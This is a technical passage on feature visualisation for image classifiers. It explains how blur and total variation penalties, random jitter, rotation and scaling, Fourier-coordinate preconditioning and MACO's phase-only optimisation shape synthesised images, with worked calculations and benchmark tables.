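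The library maximises a quantity, so the blur operation has to be written as one. Visual, a separate PyTorch library, defines the blur term as half the squared distance between the image and a blurred copy, and treats the copy as fixed when it computes the gradient. That gradient is x − blur(x), so a step against it moves the image towards its blurred copy. According to Lucent's documentation, giving the term a weight of −k is equivalent to replacing the image with (1 − k)x + k·blur(x). This is exact only for plain gradient steps of size 1. Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each value, so a weight of −1 doesn't replace the image with its blurred copy at every step.

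Libraries also define total variation differently. Lucid's version probably sums absolute differences, since Lucid runs on TensorFlow and TensorFlow's *tf.image.total_variation* does so. Visual also uses absolute differences. The Keras module *vis/regularizers.py* follows Mahendran and Vedaldi in setting β = 2 by default, and is documented as producing "blobbier" images. Lucent offers the blur term but has no ready-made objective for total variation, L1 or L2, so users have to write their own.

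### Current use

Researchers still use these penalties, now usually alongside random transformations. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used them to visualise sparse autoencoder features in a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes of photograph. The search maximises

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x),

where φ(x) is the activation of the feature and TV is the absolute form of total variation. Before each step, the program also pads, shifts, rescales and rotates the image at random. The picture for a "golf ball" feature starts as noise, then develops round shapes, and ends as objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Some texture can therefore survive a total variation penalty, at least when it is as coarse as these dimples. Since the penalties and the transformations were active together, the picture can't show how much each contributed.

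Besides the picture, Flovik used heatmaps to mark the parts of photographs that activated each feature, and changed the network's final weights to test what the features do. One photograph showed both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". When Flovik strengthened the golf ball feature's influence on the weights, the label changed to "golf ball". This confirms that the feature contributes to the class, but not that it responds to dimples in particular. In the heatmaps for a photograph of a golf ball, the class's dominant feature covered the concept as a whole, and a weaker feature picked out the surface texture.

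## Random transformations during optimisation

The effect of random transformations on fine detail depends on the unit, whereas a smoothness penalty treats fine detail the same way for every unit. A pattern tends to survive small random shifts, rotations and rescaling only if the unit keeps responding to it. *Feature Visualization* calls this transformation robustness and reports that even small transformations seem very effective.

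### Maximising an average

Let τ be a transformation drawn at random from some set, such as all shifts of up to a few pixels. Instead of s(x), the search maximises the average activation over all the draws, written E[s(τ(x))]:

x* = argmax E[s(τ(x))].

Mahendran and Vedaldi used this objective with shifts alone. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) states it for transformations in general.

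Computing the average exactly would be slow because 17 possible positions along each axis give 289 shifts, and each would need its own pass through the network at every step. Instead, the program draws one new transformation τ per step. It applies τ to a copy of the stored image, runs the network on the result and backpropagates through both the network and the transformation. If τ moved the copy three pixels to the right, backpropagation moves the gradient three pixels back to the left, so each value reaches the correct pixel in the stored image.

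The gradient from one draw can differ a lot from the average, but its average over all draws equals the gradient of E[s(τ(x))]. Training networks on small random batches of data works for the same reason. Over many steps the errors largely cancel. The Adam optimiser helps because it keeps a running average of recent gradients. It moves a parameter by about the full learning rate each step if the gradient is consistent, but barely moves it if the gradient changes sign from draw to draw.

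A pattern can raise the average activation without working under every transformation. One that gives an activation of 20 for a third of the draws and 0 for the rest has a higher average than one that always gives 6. A noise pattern can therefore survive if it produces strong enough activations under some of the transformations.

### The 2017 settings

Olah and colleagues applied six operations, in this order, at every step:

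| Operation | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pad | 16 pixels | avoid artefacts at the edges |
| Jitter (random shift) | up to 16 pixels | weaken patterns that need an exact position |
| Scale | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | weaken patterns that need an exact spacing |
| Rotate | a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 | weaken patterns that need an exact angle |
| Jitter again | up to 8 pixels | shift the rescaled, rotated image relative to the network's grid |
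| Crop | the padding | remove the added border |

They ran 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. They give a reason only for the padding, but we can infer the purpose of the other operations from what each does to an image. If "up to 16 pixels" means 17 positions along each axis, and "up to 8" means 9, the list allows about 1.3 million combinations. A run tries at most 0.2% of them, which can be enough because similar transformations usually give similar gradients.

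Scaling and rotation move the outer parts of an image more than the centre. In an image 224 pixels wide, the midpoint of the left or right edge is 112 pixels from the centre. Enlarging the image by 5% moves that point 5.6 pixels, and rotating it by 5° moves it almost 10. Neither moves the centre, so only jitter can move patterns near it by much.

Both operations also blur the image slightly. After a rotation, most new pixels fall between old ones, so the program has to interpolate. Halfway between two pixels, linear interpolation returns their average, which turns alternating values of 0 and 1 into uniform grey. The finest patterns therefore lose some of their effect on the unit even when the angle is very small.

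These settings vary. Lucid's tutorial includes a wider set, with scale factors from 0.80 to 1.19 and rotations from −10° to 9°, but its jitter is only 8 pixels and then 2. Its list of angles repeats the small ones, so about 70% of draws fall between −2° and 1°. Two images made with Lucid may therefore have been optimised under quite different transformations.

### Why shifts suppress fine detail

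The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. Take a linear unit that reads a row of pixels, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and let the image be a wave, xᵢ = cos(ωi). The frequency ω is 2π divided by the wave's period in pixels. Suppose that the program shifts the image by k pixels, where every whole number from −d to d is equally likely. The average value that the unit receives at position i is

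(1/(2d+1)) Σ cos(ω(i + k)), summed over k from −d to d.

Since cos(ωi + ωk) = cos(ωi)cos(ωk) − sin(ωi)sin(ωk), and the sine terms for k and −k cancel, this equals cos(ωi) multiplied by

sin((2d+1)ω/2) / ((2d+1) sin(ω/2)).

The wave keeps its shape, but its contribution to the average activation shrinks by this factor. The table gives the factor for d = 1 and for d = 8, which has the same 17 positions as a jitter of 0 to 16 pixels.

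| Period of the wave in pixels | Factor for d = 1 | Factor for d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (pixel-by-pixel alternation) | −0.33 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.91 | −0.22 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When a pattern alternates pixel by pixel and d = 8, nine of the 17 shifts leave it aligned with the weights and eight reverse it, so on average it keeps 1/17, or about 0.06, of its effect. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical factors multiply, so a fine checkerboard keeps only 1/289. A wave with a period of 200 pixels hardly changes over such short shifts and keeps 99% of its effect. If the factor is negative, the averaged objective favours the pattern with light and dark exchanged.

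Random shifts also weaken the effect of irregular noise. In the earlier example of a linear unit with 155,000 inputs, the best imperceptible change raised the activation by about 6.1. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, this noise matches the weights at only one of the 289 shifts. At the others it does no better than random noise, which typically changes the activation by 0.015 in either direction, so the average gain across all shifts falls to about 0.02.

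For a linear unit, then, jitter has the same effect as blurring the unit's weights, and it would erase genuine fine detail along with the noise. Jitter differs from a penalty because real networks are not linear. The earlier stripe unit has weights −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on over eight pixels. If the stripes in the image continue beyond those pixels, the unit's activation is 4 when the stripes line up with its weights and −4 when they are one pixel off. The average over the 17 shifts is 4/17, or about 0.24. If the network sets negative activations to zero, the average rises to 36/17, or about 2.1. If a unit in the next layer takes the larger output of two such filters placed one pixel apart, its activation is 4 at every shift, so jitter doesn't weaken the stripes. Total variation would penalise the stripes equally in all three cases.

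This helps explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter made images crisper, which otherwise seems to contradict the calculation. Their image for the "tree frog" class of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, had larger and sharper structures with jitter than without it. A class output presumably tolerates small shifts of a frog, so the frog's edges still raise the output after a shift. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that jitter counteracts the network's downsampling, because the gradient reaches pixels that it would otherwise mostly miss.

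Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), implemented jitter by optimising a random 227 × 227 window of a 272 × 272 pixel canvas at each step. They also found the images crisper, but the colours were still unnatural and fragments of objects still repeated without forming a coherent whole. Jitter can't be expected to remove this repetition, since shifting an image leaves its repeated patterns intact.

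### Channels and the stride grid

The calculation above concerns a neuron at a fixed position, whereas a channel objective already averages over positions. If the network had no strides or pooling, shifting the image would shift the channel's map and leave its mean activation unchanged except for edge effects, so jitter would have almost no effect.

Strides change this, because the network samples the image on a grid. In the earlier example of a filter with weights a, b and c and a stride of 2, the gradient alternated between a + c and b from one pixel to the next. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps the two values, so averaging over both positions gives every pixel (a + b + c)/2 and removes the alternation described in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. For a channel, jitter therefore mainly removes patterns aligned with the stride grid, and other fine patterns can remain.

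To do this fully, the jitter has to cover the whole grid spacing, which increases with depth. In AlexNet, according to Mahendran and Vedaldi's figures, neighbouring neurons are 4 image pixels apart in the first layer, 16 in the third to fifth convolutional layers and 32 after the last pooling step. A jitter with 17 positions is enough for a 16-pixel grid but not for a 32-pixel one. The second jitter in the 2017 recipe extends the range to 25 positions, and rotation and scaling shift the outer parts of the image further.

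Random transformations do not always fully remove the patterns that strided convolutions produce. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that Gaussian blur combined with random scaling and jitter worked best among several weak regularisers, but that these patterns were still visible. The short runs may be part of the reason, since they lasted only 20 steps and 20 draws give a rough estimate of an average over many possible shifts.

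Random rotation and scaling are less redundant than random shifts for a channel objective, because averaging over positions doesn't make a channel's response independent of angle or size. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), averaging each channel over the image made classifiers more robust to shifts, but not significantly more robust to rotation or rescaling.

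### Units that are more selective than the transformations

The method assumes that a unit's preferred pattern still activates it strongly after every transformation in the set. This is reasonable for a "ladybird" output, since a ladybird turned by 5° is still a ladybird. The assumption fails for a unit that detects a thin line at an exact angle.

Suppose such a unit has an activation of 10 for a vertical line, 0 if the line tilts by more than 2°, and 6 for a round blob at any angle. With eleven rotations from −5° to 5° in one-degree steps, the line gives an activation of 10 at five of them and averages 50/11, or about 4.5. The blob averages 6, so the search returns the blob. With rotations from −2° to 2°, or with none, it returns the line. Someone who saw only the blob would see a pattern that activates the unit less strongly than the line does, and would miss the unit's distinctive selectivity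 for near-vertical lines.

Random rotation and scaling disrupt long or finely repeated patterns the most. Rotating a line 100 pixels long by 5° about its middle moves each end sideways by more than 4 pixels, so a detector for a line 2 pixels wide no longer matches most of it. Changing the scale by 5% shifts the tenth stripe from the centre by half a stripe period. The picture for a unit that needs many evenly spaced stripes may therefore show clean stripes only near the centre.

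Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, optimised images for the neuron at the centre of each channel and found that, with large jitter, the finished image did not reliably activate that neuron strongly. Longon therefore used no jitter in two early blocks of the network, 4 pixels in some middle layers and the usual 16 elsewhere. Reducing the jitter made the images somewhat harder to interpret but the activations more accurate. Early neurons respond to only a small part of the image (11 pixels across in AlexNet's first layer), so a 16-pixel shift can move the pattern completely outside that area.

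The same paper reports that in some channels of ResNet18, the signal entering a block was stronger for a small version of a pattern, while the signal computed by the block was stronger for a larger version. The network then adds the two signals. In the block with the most such channels, 46 channels, or about 18%, met Longon's criteria for responding similarly to both versions after this addition. The similarity test allowed the activations to differ by a factor of 1.5, and it used only synthesised images. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a hidden unit is insensitive to large changes of size. The 5% changes in the 2017 recipe are much smaller than the doubling in size that Longon tested.

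In their work on Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski varied the strength of all three transformations together. They applied the transformations to the compressed representation in which the model generates images, so the jitter is measured in grid cells of that representation rather than in image pixels.

| Level | Jitter | Rotation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
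| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 |

Level 1 transformations looked best for most of the six ordinary channels compared. Dense repeating artefacts remained without transformations, while levels 2 and 3 washed out the structure. One channel showed clear hills and trees at level 1 but only abstract colour at level 3. The six sparse autoencoder features varied more, and some looked best at level 2 or 3.

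One of these features changed its apparent meaning. With weak regularisation, the picture was a muddy texture like a crowd, but strong transformations produced cables, which also appeared in the feature's dataset examples. Wide transformations can therefore reveal a pattern as well as hide one. However, mild penalties on the values of the compressed image also produced the cables, in one case only under certain noise settings. This suggests that the original search was stuck at a poor local optimum and that several kinds of disturbance could free it, so the appearance of cables under strong transformations isn't evidence that the feature tolerates rotation.

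Running the search with several transformation ranges, and with each transformation switched off in turn, would show whether the picture depends on these choices, which a single setting can't show. If a thin line turns into a blob only when rotation is on, the unit is probably selective for angle. The comparison should also include the activation of the final, untransformed image, since using transformations during the search usually lowers it.

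### Deeper and newer networks

Fel and colleagues describe it as common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. This claim comes from experience rather than a controlled test, but it fits the increase in grid spacing with depth. It also fits Szokalski and Modrzejewski's finding that they could get clear images from the early convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion without the full set of regularisers. They attribute this to the gradient having to pass through only a few convolutional blocks.

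In 2023, Fel and colleagues wrote that the 2017 method fails on modern architectures however many transformations it uses. Images synthesised for the class outputs of a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The researchers didn't see this in older networks such as VGG. Their replacement method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency and keeps only random crops and added noise as transformations.

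It is less clear why more transformations don't help. Experiments on adversarial examples suggest that some of the fine patterns are predictive features that the network also uses on photographs. If so, the network may still recognise them after a small shift or rotation, as it does a ladybird, and transformations would not remove them.

Later measurements also show poor results on newer networks, although none used the 2017 settings. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) synthesised images for ImageNet classes using Fourier coordinates and checked whether the same network assigned each image to its intended class. The share assigned correctly was 21% for ResNet-50, 16% for DenseNet121, 60% for ConvNeXt, and 25% and 17% for two large ViTs. Human viewers found many of the images repetitive and hard to recognise.

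But Görgün and colleagues used MACO's transformations for this baseline. At each step the network received a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, enlarged to full size. The search therefore favoured images in which each small region activated the class on its own, which encourages repeated patterns. The test used the whole image, in which those patterns were much smaller than in the enlarged crops. This mismatch, rather than the networks, may have caused some of the failures.

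Zhu and Cangelosi got better results from a recipe closer to the original, applying one random transformation, such as jitter, scaling or rotation, at each of 1,000 steps. For ResNet50V2 and a ViT, their images for "ladybug" showed red and black spots and those for "monarch butterfly" showed orange and black wings, though the ViT's images were more diffuse. They judged the images by eye and highlighted three easily recognised classes, so the results show that the method doesn't always fail, but not how often it works.

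Random transformations remain common even in methods that have abandoned the rest of the Lucid-style procedure. Görgün and colleagues' method matches the distribution of activations that real images produce instead of maximising an activation, but it still jitters the image at every step.

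## Preconditioning and Fourier coordinates

Penalties and random transformations change which images score well. Preconditioning, the other main part of the 2017 method, keeps the objective the same but has the optimiser adjust Fourier coefficients instead of pixel values. These coefficients describe waves of different widths and are scaled so that broad shapes develop quickly and fine detail slowly.

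### An image as a sum of waves

Any row of pixels is a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency (how many cycles fit across the row), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). In a row of 224 pixels, the frequencies run from 0, where the value is constant, to 112 cycles, where it alternates from one pixel to the next. An image is also a sum of waves, but each wave has a direction as well, so it looks like soft parallel stripes.

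The Fourier transform, F, takes an image and returns the magnitude and phase of every wave. Its inverse, F⁻¹, adds the waves to recover the image. Neither operation loses information. Programs store each wave as a complex number a + ib, whose distance from zero is the magnitude and whose angle is the phase.

Fel and colleagues write the 2017 parameterisation as

x = F⁻¹(w · z),

where z holds one complex number for each wave and w is a fixed weight that shrinks as the frequency rises. The optimiser changes z. The program multiplies z by w, adds up the waves and passes the resulting image to the network.

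The choice of these coordinates is based on the statistics of photographs. *Feature Visualization* suggests that a good first guess is a description in which the numbers are uncorrelated and similar in size. Pixel values are correlated, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Waves are uncorrelated if the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position. Their magnitudes in photographs fall roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, so setting w = 1/frequency gives a typical photograph values of z of about the same size at every frequency.

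### Why broad shapes develop first

Let uₖ be the wave with frequency k, drawn as an image of length 1. To keep the algebra short, treat zₖ as a single real number. The image is then

x = Σ wₖzₖuₖ.

If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives

∂s/∂zₖ = wₖ(uₖ · g).

A gradient step of size η therefore changes zₖ by ηwₖ(uₖ · g). When the program computes the new image, it multiplies this change by wₖ again, so the strength of the wave in the image changes by

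ηwₖ²(uₖ · g).

Gradient ascent on the pixels would have changed the image's component along uₖ by η(uₖ · g). The parameterisation therefore multiplies the step at each frequency by w². If w were the same at every frequency, the search would take the same path as an ordinary pixel search with a different step size. For plain gradient ascent, the whole effect therefore comes from the weights rather than the Fourier transform itself.

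Adam, which the recipe used, moves each entry of z by roughly the same amount per step as long as that entry's gradient is consistent. This cancels the factor of w from the chain rule, but not the one from turning z back into an image. The table gives the step at each frequency, relative to the step at 1 cycle, for an image 224 pixels wide with w = 1/frequency. The column for plain gradient ascent assumes the pixel gradient is equally strong at all frequencies.

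| Cycles across the image | Wavelength in pixels | Plain gradient ascent on z (w²) | Adam on z (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 56 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 16 | 14 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| 56 | 4 | 1/3,136 | 1/56 |
| 112 | 2 | 1/12,544 | 1/112 |

The broadest wave moves 12,544 times as fast as the finest one with plain gradient ascent, and about 112 times as fast with Adam.

### The scaling in the code

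Lucid keeps this parameterisation in a file called spatial.py. ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, published a port whose comments credit that file. It computes

w = √(width × height) / max(f, 1/size),

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel and size is the longer side of the image. In a 224 × 224 image, 1 cycle corresponds to f = 1/224 and 112 cycles to f = 1/2. The weights are 50,176 and 448, which gives the same ratio of 112. The square root is the same for all frequencies and partly cancels the inverse transform's division by the number of pixels. The maximum prevents division by zero, and gives the image's overall level (f = 0) the same weight as a wave of 1 cycle.

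For a diagonal wave, f is √(fₓ² + fᵧ²). A checkerboard that alternates in both directions has f ≈ 0.71 and a weight of about 317, so the ratio rises to 158 with Adam and about 25,000 with plain gradient ascent. The finest checkerboards are therefore the slowest patterns to form, which helps because strides introduce checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

Lucent also takes its frequency function from Lucid. Like ryanholbrook's port, it includes a "decay power", an exponent on the frequency term that defaults to 1. Both ports initialise z with small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Fourier coordinates change the starting image as well as the path of the search, because w also multiplies these initial numbers. The search starts from soft blotches, whereas a pixel search starts from noise.

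### Decorrelating the colours

Fourier coordinates deal with correlations between positions, but the red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition. If C is the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of the colour values, the decomposition finds a matrix L, with zeros above its diagonal, such that LLᵀ = C. The optimiser works with three uncorrelated values u, and the program computes the colours as Lu. If each entry of u has variance 1, the colours have covariance C, as in photographs.

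The code contains a different matrix. ryanholbrook gives it, with a label reading "ImageNet statistics", as:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

Value 1 changes all three colours almost equally, so it controls brightness. Value 2 moves red and blue in opposite directions, and value 3 moves green in the opposite direction to the other two. According to the Stack Overflow thread *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, a Cholesky factor would have three zeros in the upper right corner, which the stored matrix lacks. The matrix's name in the code refers to singular value decomposition, another way to find a matrix M with MMᵀ = C. Alexander Chebykin, a participant in the thread, multiplied the stored matrix by itself and got the covariance calculated from data, up to a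 constant factor.

The product of the matrix and its transpose implies correlations of 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. The Cholesky factor of this product has the rows (0.28, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.11, 0) and (0.23, 0.13, 0.12). With plain gradient ascent, the two matrices have the same effect because both change the colours by ηMMᵀg = ηCg. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so the choice of matrix could then affect the picture.

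In the stored matrix, the brightness column is 3.6 times as long as the red–blue column and 7.5 times as long as the column for green against red and blue. If the gradient is equally strong for all three, then by the same w² argument plain gradient ascent changes brightness about 13 times as fast as red against blue and 56 times as fast as green against the other two. Garish colours therefore take longer to build up, as fine detail does.

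Finally, the code passes each colour value through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need to enforce the pixel limits separately. A value of 0 becomes mid-grey, and very large or very negative values approach the ends of the range.

### How a preconditioner differs from a penalty

A preconditioner, such as the weights w, changes the speed and direction of the search, while a penalty changes what counts as the best image. A small example shows the difference. Suppose an activation depends on the strength a of a wave with 1 cycle and the strength b of a wave with 112 cycles:

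s = −½(a − 1)² − ½(b − 1)².

The best image has a = 1 and b = 1. If we subtract a penalty of 4.5b² from the objective, the best value of b falls to 0.1, and running the search longer doesn't change it.

Suppose the search runs without the penalty, in coordinates with w = 1/frequency, starting from a blank image with a step size of 0.5. After seven steps, a has passed 0.99. After 2,560 steps, as in the 2017 recipe, b has reached only about 0.1. The picture looks much like the one produced with the penalty, but this search isn't finished, and b takes about 58,000 steps to reach 0.9. Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 gets there in about 3,000 steps because it doesn't shrink the steps as much.

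*Feature Visualization* describes the same idea in terms of distance. The steepest direction is the one that raises the activation most for a small move of fixed length, so it depends on how length is measured. With ordinary distance, it is the gradient. If length is the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest direction moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used this perturbation in their adversarial attacks. All three directions raise the same activation, but this one contains more high-frequency detail than the gradient, while the steepest direction in decorrelated coordinates contains less.

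Adam's first step on raw pixels is almost exactly the sign perturbation, since it moves each pixel by the learning rate regardless of the size of its gradient. A pixel search with Adam therefore starts in an especially noisy direction, which makes the difference between pixel and Fourier searches look larger than it would with ordinary gradient ascent.

Unlike the two-wave example, which has a single optimum, a network has many local optima. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. A change of coordinates keeps the optima in place but moves the boundaries between their basins. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, that each minimise (t² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1.

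Suppose x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1. If they are optimised separately, x moves to 1 and y moves to −1. Suppose instead that x = p + c and y = q + c, and that gradient descent runs on p, q and the shared number c. The slope is −1.5 at x and about 0.4 at y, so a step moves q down by 0.4 units but moves c up by 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 units. As a result, y moves up, crosses zero and ends at 1. All four combinations of −1 and 1 are still minima, but more starting points now lead to the two in which x and y agree. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a shared component like this to keep landmarks such as eyes in the same place across a series of related visualisations.

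### Does it only speed up the search?

Since the optima don't move, Fourier coordinates might simply reach the image that a longer pixel search would have found. They might instead lead to a different local optimum with less fine detail, in which case they act as a regulariser. Olah and colleagues saw evidence for both possibilities and wrote that it was "hard to tell for sure".

"Feature Visualization" reports some evidence that preconditioning only speeds up the optimisation, because ordinary gradient descent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. That slower search had not converged, so its noisy images can't show where it would have ended. The paper also reports evidence that preconditioning regularises, since it seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even when every other regulariser is off.

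The second observation is weaker than it looks, because scarce fine detail could mean either that the search has settled on a smoother optimum or that it has not yet added the detail. The two-wave example has only one optimum, so the preconditioner can't steer the search elsewhere, but fine detail is still scarce after 2,560 steps. Which explanation is right matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the finished picture is a maximum of the activation. It matters less in practice to someone who always stops after a fixed number of steps, because stopping early then limits fine detail much as a penalty would.

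*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives four reasons why a new parameterisation can change the result even though the objective is the same:

- it can make the optimisation easier
- it can change the sizes of the basins of attraction
- it can restrict the search to some images
- it can describe another kind of object, such as the surface of a 3D model, from which the program then renders an image

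Fourier coordinates describe ordinary images and can represent any of them, so they affect the result only by making optimisation easier and by changing the basins of attraction, and therefore which optimum it tends to reach. The article doesn't measure how much each effect contributes.

Some of the evidence for Fourier coordinates comes from style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another by matching activations inside a network. Almost everyone used variants of VGG for this because results from other networks consistently looked poor. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of newer networks made the image hard to optimise. They got good results from GoogLeNet after switching from pixels to scaled Fourier coordinates, though they were also using random transformations.

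In the accompanying notebook, Lucid's developers switched off the Fourier and colour options and ran 512 steps. The search had "a much harder time getting to a good result", and the picture had checkerboard artefacts. They write that Lucid turns both options on by default because they had proved so useful and stable. The test supports the claim that the coordinates make optimisation easier, at least over a run of ordinary length, but the developers judged the pictures by eye.

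A direct test would start both searches from the same image and run them until the activation stopped rising. The Fourier coordinates would only have saved time if both searches ended at the same picture, but would also have regularised it if the Fourier search ended at a smoother one. Lucid has separate switches for spatial and colour decorrelation, so a user could also test each independently. Its own demonstration uses one setting for both and shows the image only up to step 2,048, which is probably too early for such a test. Comparable learning rates would also be hard to choose, since a step of 0.05 in a pixel changes the image differently from a step of 0.05 in an entry of z. Olah and colleagues gave this kind of problem as their reason for not claiming a fair comparison, although the decorrelated images seemed "a lot better" to them and developed faster.

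### High frequencies on newer networks

The weights slow the growth of fine detail but do not limit how large it can become. If the gradient at high frequencies keeps pointing in the same direction, the entries of z there can grow enough to compensate for w.

This may be what happened with the vision transformer (ViT) that Fel and colleagues tested. They used the 2017 parameterisation to synthesise ten images for the logit of each ImageNet class, and compared the images' average Fourier magnitudes with those of the training photographs. The ViT's images had far more high-frequency energy than the photographs. Images from VGG and from LeNet, an early and much smaller network, showed no such excess.

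They suggest that w stops working when a network is too deep, so high frequencies "eventually come through". The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because a ViT differs from VGG in many other ways, including how it divides up the image. The word "eventually" fits the arithmetic of preconditioning, which delays fine detail but doesn't exclude it. To that extent, the finding supports the view that Fourier coordinates speed up the formation of broad shapes and only temporarily restrain noise.

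### MACO

Fel and colleagues replaced the weights with a constraint. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), writes each complex number as a magnitude r and a phase φ, and computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)).

The magnitudes are fixed at their average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet, and the optimiser changes only the phases. At each of 256 steps, the program crops the image at random, adds noise, backpropagates through the network to the phases, and updates them with NAdam, a variant of Adam. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise, and there is no penalty weight λ or frequency weight w to choose.

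The choice to fix the magnitudes and let the phases vary is based on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended mainly on phase. Phase determines where the waves line up, and edges and dots form where many of them do. Rows with the same magnitudes can therefore look very different. For example, the rows 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, −1 both have a magnitude of exactly 2 at every frequency, but the first is a single dot and the second spreads its values over the whole row.

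An image with natural Fourier magnitudes doesn't necessarily look natural. Combining a photograph's magnitudes with random phases produces something like clouds. Fel and colleagues say the constraint ensures that visualisations lie "in the space of natural images", which is true of their frequencies but too strong as a description of the pictures.

Unlike the 2017 weights, MACO's constraint can change the optimum. If a unit responds best to uniform fine stripes, its ideal image puts nearly all the energy into one wave, which MACO doesn't allow. Fel and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal some of what a network uses, including spurious features.

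Fixing the magnitudes also prevents the total contrast from falling, so parts of the picture that hardly affect the unit still contain patterns. To help viewers ignore them, MACO averages the pixel gradients over the whole run and makes regions with small gradients transparent. Backpropagation already computes these gradients, so the transparency adds almost no computation.

### The benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO, the Fourier parameterisation and a pixel search on FlexiViT, a ViT and ResNetV2. The Fourier parameterisation and the pixel search both used ten transformations from Lucid. For each method and network they made 500 images, each for the logit of a different ImageNet class.

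The plausibility score measures how far an image is from photographs of its class, using activations in the network's intermediate layers. The FID score compares the whole set of synthesised images with a set of photographs, using the last layer of another classifier, Inception v3. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
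| Plausibility | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Plausibility | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| FID | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| FID | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |

On the ViT, MACO's plausibility distance is 40% lower than the Fourier method's. The Fourier method improves on pixels by only 3% to 5% across the three networks, and its FID score on FlexiViT is slightly worse than that of pixels. Fourier coordinates made a clearly visible difference on GoogLeNet but added little in this comparison, where ten transformations were already in place.

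Both scores are higher for images that resemble photographs, and MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs, so part of its lead follows from its design. In a third, less circular test, Fel and colleagues ran six other classifiers on the images and recorded how often each one predicted the intended class.

| Classifier shown the images | FlexiViT images, MACO / Fourier | ViT images, MACO / Fourier | ResNetV2 images, MACO / Fourier |
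|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68% / 38% | 48% / 37% | 93% / 36% |
| VGG16 | 64% / 30% | 50% / 30% | 90% / 20% |
| Xception | 85% / 61% | 73% / 62% | 97% / 64% |
| EfficientNet | 88% / 25% | 63% / 25% | 82% / 21% |
| ConvNeXt | 96% / 52% | 84% / 55% | 93% / 60% |
| DenseNet | 84% / 32% | 66% / 31% | 93% / 25% |

MACO's images did better in all 18 comparisons. Averaged over the six classifiers, recognition rose from 40% to 81% for FlexiViT, from 40% to 64% for the ViT and from 38% to 91% for ResNetV2. An image that exploits only one network's quirks shouldn't transfer this well. But patterns that most classifiers share also transfer better, so a faithful picture of something peculiar to one network would score badly.

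The gains on the benchmark may not come from fixed magnitudes alone, because MACO also used different transformations from the other two methods. In a separate ablation, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one at a time, which gives some evidence of how much activation is lost by making the images readable. They also tested whether the images help people predict a network's responses. All the benchmark images were for class outputs, so the scores don't cover hidden units.

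### Current use

Researchers still use both parameterisations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (June 2026) uses Fourier coordinates to visualise sparse autoencoder features of a network trained on more than 100,000 images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. The researchers report that the visualisations matched structures they recognised, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

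*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, December 2025) uses MACO as one step in explaining a classifier's decision in words. For each photograph, the method finds the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class and synthesises an image that activates all six. It then looks for the text descriptions that best match the network's features for that image.

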